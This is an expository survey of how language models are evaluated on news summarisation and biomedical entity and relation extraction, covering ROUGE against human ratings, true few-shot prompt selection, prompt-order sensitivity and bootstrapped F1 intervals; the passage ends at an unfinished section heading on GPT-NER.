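OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, described the model as beginning to learn summarisation from raw text, with no task-specific training data. It also noted that web text contains natural demonstrations of many tasks. A long post followed by "TL;DR:" and a short version is one such demonstration. GPT-2 therefore applied a pattern from informal writing to a new dataset of news stories, and did so badly.

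### GPT-3 against fine-tuned summarisers

Three years later, the results looked very different. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems:

- text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, which received only an instruction
- BRIO, a specialised summariser with one version fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and another on XSum, a set of BBC stories with one-sentence summaries
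- T0, which had trained on both datasets along with many other tasks.

OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data, so the old test articles might have been in it. Goyal and colleagues therefore collected 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, all from March to June 2022. Their prompt included the article and asked for a summary of three sentences for CNN articles and one for BBC articles. GPT-3 wrote the requested number of sentences in 98% of cases.

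For each set, the researchers recruited 60 people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. US residents read the CNN articles and UK residents read the BBC ones. Three people judged each article, choosing the best and worst of the three summaries, with ties allowed. They had no definition of quality and judged the summaries by what they would like to see when browsing the web. The table shows the percentage of articles on which a majority picked each system.

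| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58 | 9 | 57 | 15 |
| BRIO | 36 | 24 | 20 | 56 |
| T0 | 8 | 67 | 30 | 29 |

GPT-3 won clearly on both sets, though the three annotators chose it unanimously on fewer than 30% of the articles. The CNN result is more informative. XSum's creators removed the first sentence of each story and used it as the reference summary, so BRIO's XSum version had learned to supply a missing opening. Given whole articles, it produced obviously defective output about 30% of the time. The researchers replaced these outputs with other candidates or deleted the article's first sentence and tried again, which often led to factual errors. BRIO may therefore have done poorly on the BBC articles mostly because of a bad training set.

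Length may also have played a part. The reported averages imply that GPT-3's CNN summaries had about 68 words, against 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0, and some annotators complained that T0's were too short.

Goyal and colleagues then computed ROUGE on 500 articles from each of four older test sets. The ROUGE-L scores put the systems in a different order:

| Test set | Fine-tuned system | T0 | GPT-3 |
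|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 31.4 (BRIO) | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| DailyMail | 39.2 (BRIO) | 34.0 | 28.1 |
| XSum | 41.0 (BRIO) | 35.8 | 20.6 |
| Newsroom | 35.7 (PEGASUS) | 21.4 | 22.2 |

PEGASUS is another fine-tuned summariser. GPT-3 scored higher than T0 only on Newsroom, the one dataset of the four that T0 had not trained on. This suggests that much of T0's advantage on the other three came from training on their reference summaries. GPT-3 even scored below the published results for copying an article's first three sentences.

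The ROUGE scores and the annotators' judgements cover different articles, so the two tables don't strictly show opposite results for the same summaries. However, the researchers saw no difference in the quality of GPT-3's summaries of the older articles. Automatic measures that need no reference summary did not match the annotators' ranking either. GPT-3 scored low on several of these that check facts, although the researchers rarely found errors in its summaries.

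Annotators also compared GPT-3's summaries focused on a named person, organisation or place with those from CTRLSum, a fine-tuned model built for such requests. They preferred GPT-3 for about 70% of 200 article-and-name pairs. Results were mixed for broader topics. When asked who the defendant was in a story about classified documents at Donald Trump's home, GPT-3 listed the FBI and the Department of Justice as well as Trump.

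### Instruction tuning, size and the reference summaries

Goyal and colleagues tested only one prompted GPT-3 model, so they couldn't tell what made it good. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) compared ten models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They tested all ten with five demonstrations, and also tested six OpenAI models with none. Three of those six were plain GPT-3 models, and three were instruction-tuned models of apparently matching sizes.

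The articles were 100 each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Three paid annotators rated every summary on whether it was faithful to the article (yes or no), how coherent it was (1 to 5) and how relevant its content was (1 to 5). A selection of the average ratings shows the main findings:

| System | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | Coherent | Relevant | XSum: faithful | Coherent | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
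| GPT-3 175B, zero-shot | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| Instruct 350M, zero-shot | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 3.90 | 3.87 |
| Instruct 175B, zero-shot | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| GPT-3 175B, five-shot | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 | 0.69 | 4.69 | 4.03 |
| Instruct 175B, five-shot | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |
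| Reference summaries | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |

Without demonstrations, the smallest instruction-tuned model did better than a model 500 times its size that had no instruction tuning. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning, not scale, was the key to zero-shot summarisation. They had to infer the tuned models' sizes from the model names, but the gap is wide enough that a moderate error would not change the conclusion.

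The fourth row complicates this conclusion. With five demonstrations, plain GPT-3 matched BRIO on CNN/DailyMail, so it could already summarise news. Zero-shot, it often failed to follow the instruction or strayed from the task. In one case, after summarising a story about an expensive handbag, it added "What is the main idea of the article?" The demonstrations brought out an existing ability, as they had in the translation tests of FLAN's untuned version.

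The references, in the last row, got lower ratings than most of the systems. They were not written as summaries of the text the systems received. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet points that accompanied stories on the two news sites. XSum uses each story's opening, which is removed from the text and often contains facts found nowhere else in the story, so annotators judged only 37% of the XSum references faithful.

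To set a better human standard, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues paid six freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles in about 50 words each. On the same rating scales, the writers averaged 0.93 for faithfulness, 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, while the largest instruction-tuned model averaged 0.98, 4.26 and 4.40. When a separate group of annotators directly compared summaries of similar length, they liked the model's and the writers' equally. The model copied much more from the articles, with copied stretches averaging 12.1 words against 2.1 for the writers.

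### Why ROUGE can reverse the readers' verdict

ROUGE measures word overlap with a dataset's reference summaries, so a fine-tuned summariser scores higher by imitating them. The CNN references read like three disconnected bullet points, a format that a prompted model has not been trained or instructed to follow. If it writes a coherent paragraph instead, its word overlap falls, even though readers may prefer the summary.

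Unfaithful references make ROUGE even less reliable. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues ranked the systems by ROUGE-L and by human ratings, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L agreed fairly well with ratings of relevance, at 0.72. On XSum, its agreement with ratings of faithfulness was −0.27, so systems closer to the references tended to be less faithful. When the researchers used the freelance writers' summaries as references, the relationship became positive. ROUGE was also more useful for comparing prompted models with one another than with fine-tuned ones.

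The reversal also appears between fine-tuned models, so it does not depend on prompting. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained one copy of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on the CNN/DailyMail reference summaries and another on human choices between summaries. The first had the higher average ROUGE, 31.1 against 28.7, but labellers preferred the second's summaries on 80% of 1,024 test articles.

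But this experiment also shows why human preferences need checking. The preferred model copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. Labellers chose its output over the reference summary for 84% of articles, and chose the article's first three sentences over the reference for 89%. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. It was a fairly good sign, since the researchers found 29 of 30 summaries from this model accurate, against 19 of 30 from the model trained on references and 6 of 30 from GPT-2 without fine-tuning. Even so, the labellers were probably not judging everything that makes a summary good.

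Each measure therefore supports a narrower claim than "better at summarising". The ROUGE scores show that BRIO reproduces the references of its training dataset more closely than GPT-3 does. The votes show that a particular group of readers, asked a loosely worded question about these summaries, preferred GPT-3's. A system can do better on either measure without any transfer to an unseen task.

### Training on summaries and on preferences

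The readers' votes are also weaker evidence of transfer because OpenAI may have trained GPT-3's tuned versions to write summaries that people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had demonstrated a way to do this in 2019. Labellers picked the best of four candidate summaries of an article, and a second network learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to write summaries that this network scored highly. The articles in GPT-2's training prompts even ended with "TL;DR:".

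Labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 human judgments to the version without that training on 91% of CNN/DailyMail articles. The researchers warned against reading too much into this result because the same pool of labellers had supplied the training data, and a model can learn that pool's quirks. Goyal and colleagues used different people, but both groups probably prefer fluent, complete summaries.

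Goyal and colleagues acknowledged that text-davinci-002's training on human preferences may have included summaries. They did not know the details, but OpenAI had tuned an earlier model in the same series on tasks that included summarisation, though not, as far as Goyal and colleagues knew, on the standard news datasets. They argued that their findings about metrics hold either way. This is correct, because ROUGE underrates summaries that readers like, regardless of how the model learned to write them. But if the tuning included summaries, the results are weaker evidence of transfer to an unseen task, because only the articles, and perhaps the style of news summary, were new.

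The finding on instruction tuning has the same weakness. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues suggested three possible causes for the effect of instruction tuning: the summaries in the tuning data, learning from human preferences, and practice on many other tasks. Only the third would be transfer from other tasks, and their experiment could not separate the three.

Plain GPT-3 with five demonstrations avoids this confound because it had neither instruction tuning nor preference training. Its ratings on CNN/DailyMail are the best evidence in these studies that a model can summarise news well without any fine-tuning on summaries. They don't show that it can do an unseen task, since its pretraining text very probably contained many summaries, and the test articles were years old.

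### What demonstrations add

Demonstrations mostly showed plain GPT-3 what to write and where to stop. Instruction-tuned models usually don't need this help, and in Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues' test the largest one gained nothing from five demonstrations on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83, but its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. The demonstrations were reference summaries, and the model apparently learned from them both to write a smooth opening sentence and to include facts that the article did not contain.

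Aly, Soliman and AbdelAziz (2025) provide evidence on length and style in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks*. They tested six open models with zero to seven demonstrations. The models included Mixtral, a 47-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, and three sizes of Llama 2. They scored the summaries with ROUGE and BERTScore, which compares meanings using BERT's internal representations, but collected no human ratings.

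The clearest gains came on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with short summaries. These are Mixtral's ROUGE-1 scores:

| Prompt | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| "Summarize the following dialogue." | 33.7 |
| The same, with "in a few words" added | 38.8 |
| One demonstration | 41.6 |
| Three demonstrations | 43.2 |
| Five demonstrations | 44.4 |
| Seven demonstrations | 45.9 |

Adding four words to the instruction accounted for about 5 of the 12 points between the first row and the last. Much of the benefit of demonstrations may therefore come from showing how short the summary should be. The rest could come from wording, the choice of content or a better grasp of the task, and ROUGE does not distinguish between these. PEGASUS, which was fine-tuned on the dataset, still scored higher, at 54.4.

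Demonstrations were less reliable on news. The largest Llama 2 model scored 38.2 on CNN/DailyMail with the best zero-shot prompt, 38.3 with one demonstration, 29.8 with three, 33.1 with five and 41.0 with seven. If the model were steadily learning the task from examples, its score should not drop so far before improving. Newer models can accept hundreds of demonstrations, far more than these prompts contained.

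### Longer documents and newer models

Aly and colleagues also tested scientific papers, using their abstracts as references. The papers averaged almost 5,000 words, too long for several of the models, so the researchers cut them to fit. The wording of the prompt again had a large effect. All six models scored higher on ROUGE-1 when asked for "the main points and findings" than when asked for a "TLDR" to serve as a formal abstract. Gemma, a Google model with 7 billion weights, scored 40.1 with the first prompt and 22.5 with the second. "TLDR", which had helped GPT-2, probably led to summaries that were too short, since the abstracts averaged 220 words.

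Cutting a paper short loses its ending, so the researchers also tried summarising it in pieces and then summarising those summaries. This raised Mixtral's ROUGE-1 from 37.4 to 40.0 and the largest Llama 2 model's from 35.5 to 38.1, but slightly lowered the scores of two other models. Word overlap doesn't measure whether these summaries were accurate, and in a specialist field it takes an expert to notice a wrong number or a reversed finding.

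Summarising several documents is harder still, because the model must also find and merge repeated information. *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) splits this work into six smaller tasks, including marking the important passages, grouping those that report the same fact and fusing them into sentences. Small models trained for each task generally did better than ChatGPT without fine-tuning. The correct answers came from the choices of particular professional summarisers, so the trained models had again had a chance to learn those summarisers' preferences.

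Aly and colleagues published in 2025, but their models date from 2023 and early 2024. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable and can process far longer documents. The effects of length and reference style are more likely to persist, because they come from the datasets and the metric. The old references also become less useful as models improve, because low overlap with bullet points no longer indicates a poor summary once a model writes summaries as well as a paid writer.

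### Language models as judges, and how many judgments to collect

Human ratings are slow and costly, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to judge instead. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, checked how often such a judge picks the same winner as people. They compared summaries by GPT-4 and two open models, FlanT5 and StableLM, on three news datasets. Annotators ranked the summaries overall and for three specific purposes, which gave 36 comparisons between pairs of models.

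| Automatic judge | Same winner as the annotators |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, given the annotators' instructions | 78% |
| ROUGE-1 | 78% |
| BERTScore | 56% |
| G-Eval, in which a language model scores each summary | 44% |

GPT-4 did no better than ROUGE, which counts shared words, and G-Eval did worse than expected by chance. The test was also awkward for GPT-4 as a judge because 24 of the 36 comparisons included its own summaries. ROUGE's good result does not contradict Goyal and colleagues, because none of the three summarisers was fine-tuned to imitate one dataset, as BRIO was. These figures apply to a judge from 2023, and newer ones may agree with people more often. But a model judge trained on human preferences may favour the same features that a summariser trained in the same way produces, so its favourable judgement is even weaker evidence of transfer than a reader's.

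Shaib and colleagues drew 1,000 smaller samples from their 100 annotated articles per dataset to find out how many articles a comparison needs. The winner occasionally changed with 25 articles but never with 50, although the winning margin still varied considerably at 50.

Fifty is enough only when the preference is clear. In one of their comparisons, annotators preferred StableLM to FlanT5 on just 54% of the articles. If each article yields one independent verdict, a true preference of 54% would produce the wrong winner in roughly a quarter of samples of 50. A standard approximation gives the number of articles needed for an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level:

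n ≈ 2 / (p − 0.5)²

Here p is the true share of articles on which readers prefer the better system.

| True preference | Articles needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 54% | 1,250 |

The results also depend on what annotators are asked. StableLM beat GPT-4 on only 21% of CNN/DailyMail articles when annotators ranked the summaries overall, but on 76% when they chose the one that best captured the main details. Testing more articles would not reconcile these results, because the two questions measure different things.

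Extra articles also cannot make up for having few annotators. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had six people compare the model's summaries with the freelance writers' summaries. The overall result was a tie, but agreement between the six was close to chance. Each fairly consistently preferred either the model or the writers. One of them had written some of the freelance summaries, paraphrasing heavily as the writers usually did, and still preferred the model's more literal summaries 57% of the time.

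## GPT-3 against small fine-tuned models on biomedical names

With five demonstrations in the prompt, plain GPT-3 summarised news about as well as a fine-tuned system. It did much worse at finding names in medical research papers. *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues, 2022) compared it on this task with language models hundreds of times smaller. GPT-3 and the smaller models had the same 100 labelled examples, which makes the comparison unusually fair.

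### One hundred labelled examples for each side

The tests came from BLURB, a collection of biomedical language tasks. Five were NER datasets: two for diseases, two for genes and related entities, and one for chemicals. The other three tested relation extraction, deciding whether and how two things named in a text are connected, such as whether one drug changes the effect of another.

The small models were PubMedBERT and BioBERT, pretrained on biomedical papers, and RoBERTa, pretrained on general text. The researchers fine-tuned each one on the 100 examples. They used the original GPT-3, without instruction tuning. For each test sentence, they put up to ten of the most similar examples from the same 100 in GPT-3's prompt (up to five for relations).

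An NER prompt had three parts: a general instruction, some words to introduce the sentence, and some words just before the answer. This invented example has the same structure, with one demonstration:

```
List the diseases mentioned in the sentence.

Sentence: Two patients developed seizures after the infusion.
Diseases: seizures

Sentence: The nurse recorded each dose in the chart.
Diseases:
```

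The correct continuation is an empty list, which turned out to be a difficult answer for GPT-3.

The researchers compared eight prompt wordings per dataset by leave-one-out cross-validation. They hid one of the 100 examples, prompted GPT-3 with some of the others, checked its answer for the hidden one, and repeated this for every example. They chose the number of demonstrations the same way.

They also adjusted GPT-3's output probabilities. For NER, they raised the scores of all tokens in the test sentence so that GPT-3 would copy names from it rather than invent them. In a smaller test on disease names, removing this adjustment lowered F1 from 46.3 to 42.6, while replacing the similar demonstrations with random ones lowered it by only one point.

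For relation extraction, they corrected GPT-3's bias towards certain labels regardless of the input. They replaced the sentence and the two names with "N/A", recorded each label's probability, and rescaled the probabilities so that all labels were equally likely. They then applied the same rescaling to the real inputs.

The researchers repeated the main experiment with three sets of 100 examples and scored at most 1,000 test examples per dataset. The table gives average F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for GPT-3 and for RoBERTa, the small model without special biomedical training.

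| Dataset | What to find | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR-disease | Diseases | 67.7 | 43.6 |
| BC5CDR-chem | Chemicals | 84.6 | 73.0 |
| NCBI-disease | Diseases | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| JNLPBA | Genes and related entities | 65.0 | 48.3 |
| BC2GM | Genes | 52.7 | 41.4 |
| DDI | Interactions between drugs | 38.4 | 16.1 |
| ChemProt | Relations between chemicals and proteins | 33.4 | 25.9 |
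| GAD | Links between genes and diseases | 70.3 | 66.0 |

The three small models averaged between 67.1 and 68.2 over the five NER datasets, while GPT-3 averaged 51.5. Biomedical pretraining cannot explain the gap, since RoBERTa, which lacks it, did about as well as the two specialised models. Luck in the choice of the 100 examples cannot explain it either, because the standard deviation of NER scores across the three sets of examples was mostly below 3 points.

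The relation extraction results are less clear. The researchers wrote that the fine-tuned models beat GPT-3 on every dataset, but GPT-3 scored higher than PubMedBERT on GAD, where PubMedBERT reached 60.2. The small models' GAD scores also varied by 6 to 7 points between training sets, so that comparison is inconclusive.

### Why GPT-3 missed so many names

GPT-3's average precision on NER was 55.1, against 64.0 for RoBERTa. Its recall was much further behind, at 49.7 against 71.2. The researchers traced much of the gap to sentences without entities, which make up as much as half of BC5CDR-disease. When they removed these sentences, GPT-3's F1 rose from 43.6 to 59.8 and RoBERTa's from 67.7 to 70.4. The F1 gap fell from 24 points to 11, so sentences without a disease accounted for more than half of it.

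A fine-tuned tagger decides for each token whether it belongs to a name, so a sentence without names needs no special treatment. GPT-3 has to infer from the demonstrations when to give an empty answer. To test this, the researchers took prompts with two demonstrations, one that named a disease and one that didn't, and added a third that named none. The probability of an empty answer rose from 19% to 49% on sentences that named no disease, and from 16% to 41% on sentences that did. GPT-3 had apparently learned how often answers were empty, but very little about which sentences should get an empty answer. This counts more directly than a low F1 score against the idea that it had learned the task from the prompt.

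On drug interactions, GPT-3 made the opposite mistake and rarely answered that two drugs were unrelated. The 100 training examples were spread evenly over the relation types, whereas most test pairs had no relation. This mismatch probably lowered precision for both models, but more for GPT-3 (9.6) than for RoBERTa (25.5).

More labelled data did not help GPT-3 catch up with the small models. As the number of available examples rose to 200 and then 500, its disease score improved at about the same rate as theirs, and its drug-interaction score fell further behind. However, GPT-3 still used the prompt chosen with 100 examples, and its prompt could hold only a few demonstrations at a time.

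The researchers left open whether the problem came from biomedical text or from the empty answers. They noted that another 2022 study had found GPT-3 good at extracting information from clinical text. They also acknowledged trying few prompts, and results from a prompt that suits a model poorly may understate its ability.

### The true few-shot rule

Trying more prompts would have required a way to choose among them. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers often chose prompts using a large labelled set, then reported the result as learning from a handful of examples. If someone tries twelve prompts, each with five demonstrations, and keeps the one that scores best on 1,000 other labelled sentences, the method has used at least 1,005 labelled sentences. A fair comparison would be with a model fine-tuned on all of them.

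Perez and colleagues called this "tuned" few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, every choice, including the prompt wording, the number of demonstrations and any training settings, depends only on the few labelled examples stated in the claim. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues followed this rule for both GPT-3 and the small models, so they used cross-validation within the 100 examples.

Perez and colleagues measured how much the extra labels help by testing nine models, up to the largest GPT-3, on completing facts such as "The birthplace of Dante was". For each of 41 types of fact, they had about twelve prompts and five labelled examples. Prompts chosen by cross-validation on the five examples scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt, closing only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21%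 of the time, against 9% for a random pick.

The gap probably overstates the real difference a little, because Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its accuracy on the test examples, and the top score is usually partly luck. Scores are also inflated this way in practice. More labelled examples, up to 40, did not clearly make the choice of prompt more reliable in the models they tested.

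The rule also matters for fine-tuning. Perez and colleagues used cross-validation to choose two training settings for ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a smaller model on 32 examples. Its average score on a standard collection of language tasks was 73.0, against 77.2 with the best settings. Schick and Schütze replied in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* that a related method performs strongly without extra labels if it is set up correctly. That method combines instructions with fine-tuning, so its success does not show that people can pick good prompts for a model whose weights stay fixed.

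Even a zero-shot score can depend on labelled examples. CLIP is a model that classifies images from written descriptions. Perez and colleagues found from the published code that its developers had tuned its prompts on 1.28 million labelled training images. The prompts alone raised its "zero-shot" accuracy by 5%. Perez and colleagues recommended that researchers count every labelled example that influenced any decision, list all the prompts they considered, and ideally run the final test only once.

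### Order, format and the choice of demonstrations

Prompt selection matters because sensible prompts can score very differently. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put four labelled snippets of film reviews in a prompt and tested all 24 possible orders. Models classified over 85% of new snippets correctly as positive or negative with some orders, but the same models were close to 50%, which is chance, with others. In the bad cases, they usually gave one label far too often.

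The researchers also could not find an order of examples that worked well in general. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next size down. The largest GPT-3 was consistent on film reviews, averaging 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points when distinguishing subjective sentences from objective ones.

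Formatting can matter as much. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and changed only details such as capitalisation, spacing, and the punctuation between a field's name and its content. They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification tasks. The median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-3.5, tested on a larger set of formats, had a median difference of 6.4 points.

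Such differences can change which model looks better. When one of two Llama 2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, the other won by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the range of scores across several formats.

Newer models are steadier but still sensitive to the choice and order of demonstrations. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen models, including Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights and GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. They drew ten sets of demonstrations per task and put each set into ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 across sets. For GPT-5 nano, it was 2.3 across orders and 2.0 across sets.

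These numbers are standard deviations and Sclar and colleagues' 7.5 is a range, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. For roughly bell-shaped scores, the best of ten results is on average about three standard deviations above the worst, so a standard deviation of 2 points implies a range of about 6. Li, Wang and colleagues also showed that about 250 labelled examples were enough to find a nearly optimal order, though those examples would count under the true few-shot rule.

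In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis tested five small open models on inference between sentences, with ten random draws of demonstrations. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion weights, averaged 61.4% on science questions over the ten draws, and the 95% interval for that average was 4.1 points either way. This implies a standard deviation of nearly 6 points for a single draw, which is the more relevant figure for a user who writes one prompt. For Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, the same calculation on an easier dataset gives about 0.2 points. The study also picked each model's best number of demonstrations on the evaluation data, so its headline scores are tuned few-shot results.

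These tests all cover classification or reasoning, but biomedical NER is sensitive to prompting too. Ge, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition*, raised GPT-4's average F1 over five datasets by 12% by giving the prompt a more structured set of components. That alters the prompt more than moving a comma does, but a paper that tested only one prompt could have reported either the lower or the higher score.

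### How precise is an F1 score?

Even with a fixed prompt, a score from a limited test set is uncertain. Suppose a system finds 400 of 500 gold entities, a recall of 0.80. If each entity is an independent trial, the standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.018

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 percentage points, on either side of the estimate, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

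Variation between prompts adds further uncertainty. If recall varies between sets of demonstrations with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as accuracy did in Li, Wang and colleagues' tests, the two sources combine to √(1.8² + 2.3²), or about 2.9 points. The interval widens to about 5.7 points either way. A 3-point improvement reported from one run with one prompt may therefore be due to chance.

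Assuming that entities are independent is also too generous, because an abstract about one disease may name it ten times, and a system that misses it once will often miss it every time. The simple formula for a proportion does not apply to F1, because F1 depends on the number of false positives, which is not fixed in advance.

Bootstrapping over documents deals with both problems. The researcher counts true positives, false positives and false negatives in each document, then draws documents at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set. The researcher adds up the sample's counts, computes F1, and repeats the sampling and scoring several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting scores.

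Here is the calculation for an invented test set of three abstracts, with two of the possible draws:

| Abstracts | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 1 | 84.2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 50.0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 2 | 85.7 |
| A, B, C (the real test set) | 17 | 3 | 8 | 75.6 |
| A, B, B (one draw) | 14 | 4 | 11 | 65.1 |
| A, A, C (another draw) | 22 | 4 | 4 | 84.6 |

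Three abstracts are far too few for a usable interval, but they show why whole documents have to be drawn. Drawing single entities would break up the misses in abstract B and make the score look more stable than it is.

*PrionNER* (Dao, Ly and colleagues, 2026) provides a realistic example. Its dataset covers prion diseases, a group of rare and fatal brain disorders, and its test portion has 1,806 entities in only 70 abstracts, about 26 in each. If hits and misses were independent, a recall of 0.80 would have a confidence interval of plus or minus 1.8 points. If those within an abstract had a correlation of just 0.05, the interval would widen by a factor of √(1 + 25 × 0.05), to plus or minus about 2.8 points.

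To compare two systems, a researcher should score both on the same drawn documents in each round and use the interval for the difference, since a hard abstract tends to lower both scores. To include variation between prompts, the researcher must also run several prompts and draw one at random in each round. None of this casts doubt on the main result from 2022, an average gap of about 16 points on NER. It matters more for later studies, which often report much smaller differences.

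### Newer models on biomedical names

Several later studies use the NCBI disease dataset. The scores below are only roughly comparable, because the studies did not all use the same test sentences or procedures.

| Model and source | Labelled data available | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted (Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues) | 100 examples | 51.4 |
| PubMedBERT, fine-tuned (Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues) | 100 examples | 68.0 |
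| GPT-4, no demonstrations (Chen and colleagues) | None in the prompt | 58.3 |
| GPT-4, five demonstrations (Chen and colleagues) | Five in the prompt | 63.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned (Chen and colleagues) | Training set | 86.8 |
| PubMedBERT, fine-tuned (cited by Chen and colleagues) | Training set | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, four prompting methods (Li, Zhang and colleagues) | Training set | 62.3–77.7 |
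| Gemini 3.1 Pro, four prompting methods (Li, Zhang and colleagues) | Training set | 81.7–82.3 |

The GPT-4 and Llama 2 results come from *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its PubMedBERT score comes from earlier work, so the comparison is between PubMedBERT fine-tuned on thousands of labelled sentences and GPT-4 given at most five. It shows that plentiful labels helped more than a better general model did at that point, which differs from the 2022 finding.

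Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the DeepSeek and Gemini scores, from October 2026, in *A Guideline-Augmented Multi-Agent Framework for Schema-as-Code Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*. All four methods could draw on the 5,432 training sentences without changing the model's weights. The paper's new method uses those sentences to write annotation rules, such as where a disease name should begin and end, then checks the rules against the labels. It beat the best alternative by 7 points with DeepSeek but by only 0.04 points with Gemini, far less than the uncertainty from sampling alone.

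On NCBI, the 2022 advice to fine-tune a small model on 100 examples probably no longer holds. One of the four methods, which Li, Zhang and colleagues describe as zero-shot, scored 82.2 with Gemini, 14 points above PubMedBERT with 100 labels. On the BC2GM gene dataset it scored 65.4, against PubMedBERT's 56.5. But both datasets have been public for over a decade, so Gemini may have been trained on their labels. PubMedBERT fine-tuned on the full training set is still well ahead on NCBI.

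PrionNER is a better test in this respect because its labels were new in 2026, although the abstracts themselves were already public. Dao and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 247 labelled abstracts and compared them with models that received only instructions. These are the results for 15 broad entity types, leaving out nested and broken-up names:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
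| PubMedBERT, fine-tuned | 81.9 | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, zero-shot | 78.3 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4, zero-shot | 72.5 | 58.8 | 64.9 |

Four years after the 2022 study, the prompted models still trailed mainly on recall. The cause may be different, because they were given no demonstrations that could bias them towards empty answers. They also had no examples of what these annotators chose to mark. The two annotators, labelling independently, agreed with an F1 of 81.8, almost the same as PubMedBERT's score, so there was little room for a model to do better. Dao and colleagues did not test the large models with demonstrations, so the result does not show which approach makes better use of the same labels.

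Large models can also be fine-tuned. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025), GPT-4o mini with a few demonstrations scored 77.6 on names of rare diseases, ahead of the much smaller fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT at 70.4. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini raised its score to 83.7. On names of ordinary diseases, GPT-4o mini scored 51.8 with demonstrations and 70.2 after fine-tuning, while BioClinicalBERT scored 49.1. Training on labelled data still helped, but the small model no longer outperformed the prompted large one.

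At least one test of relation extraction has reversed the 2022 ranking. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2026) reports a score of 89 for OpenAI's o1 with one demonstration, against 63 for the best small fine-tuned model. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 86 with one demonstration and 87 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped the older Gemini 1.0 Pro more in *Fine-Tuning Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2026), raising its score from 70 with a few demonstrations to 89 when the training set was balanced, but only to 72 with the full, unbalanced set.

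## GPT-NER and what retrieved examples contribute

With 100 labelled examples, GPT-3 trailed small fine-tuned models on biomedical names by about 16 points. A year later, *GPT-NER* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used a newer version of GPT-3 to find names in the CoNLL-2003 news stories and came within two points of a fine-tuned BERT without changing GPT-3's weights. However, GPT-NER picked its demonstrations from thousands of labelled sentences, using another model already fine-tuned to find names. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the score was due to GPT-3.

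### How GPT-NER works

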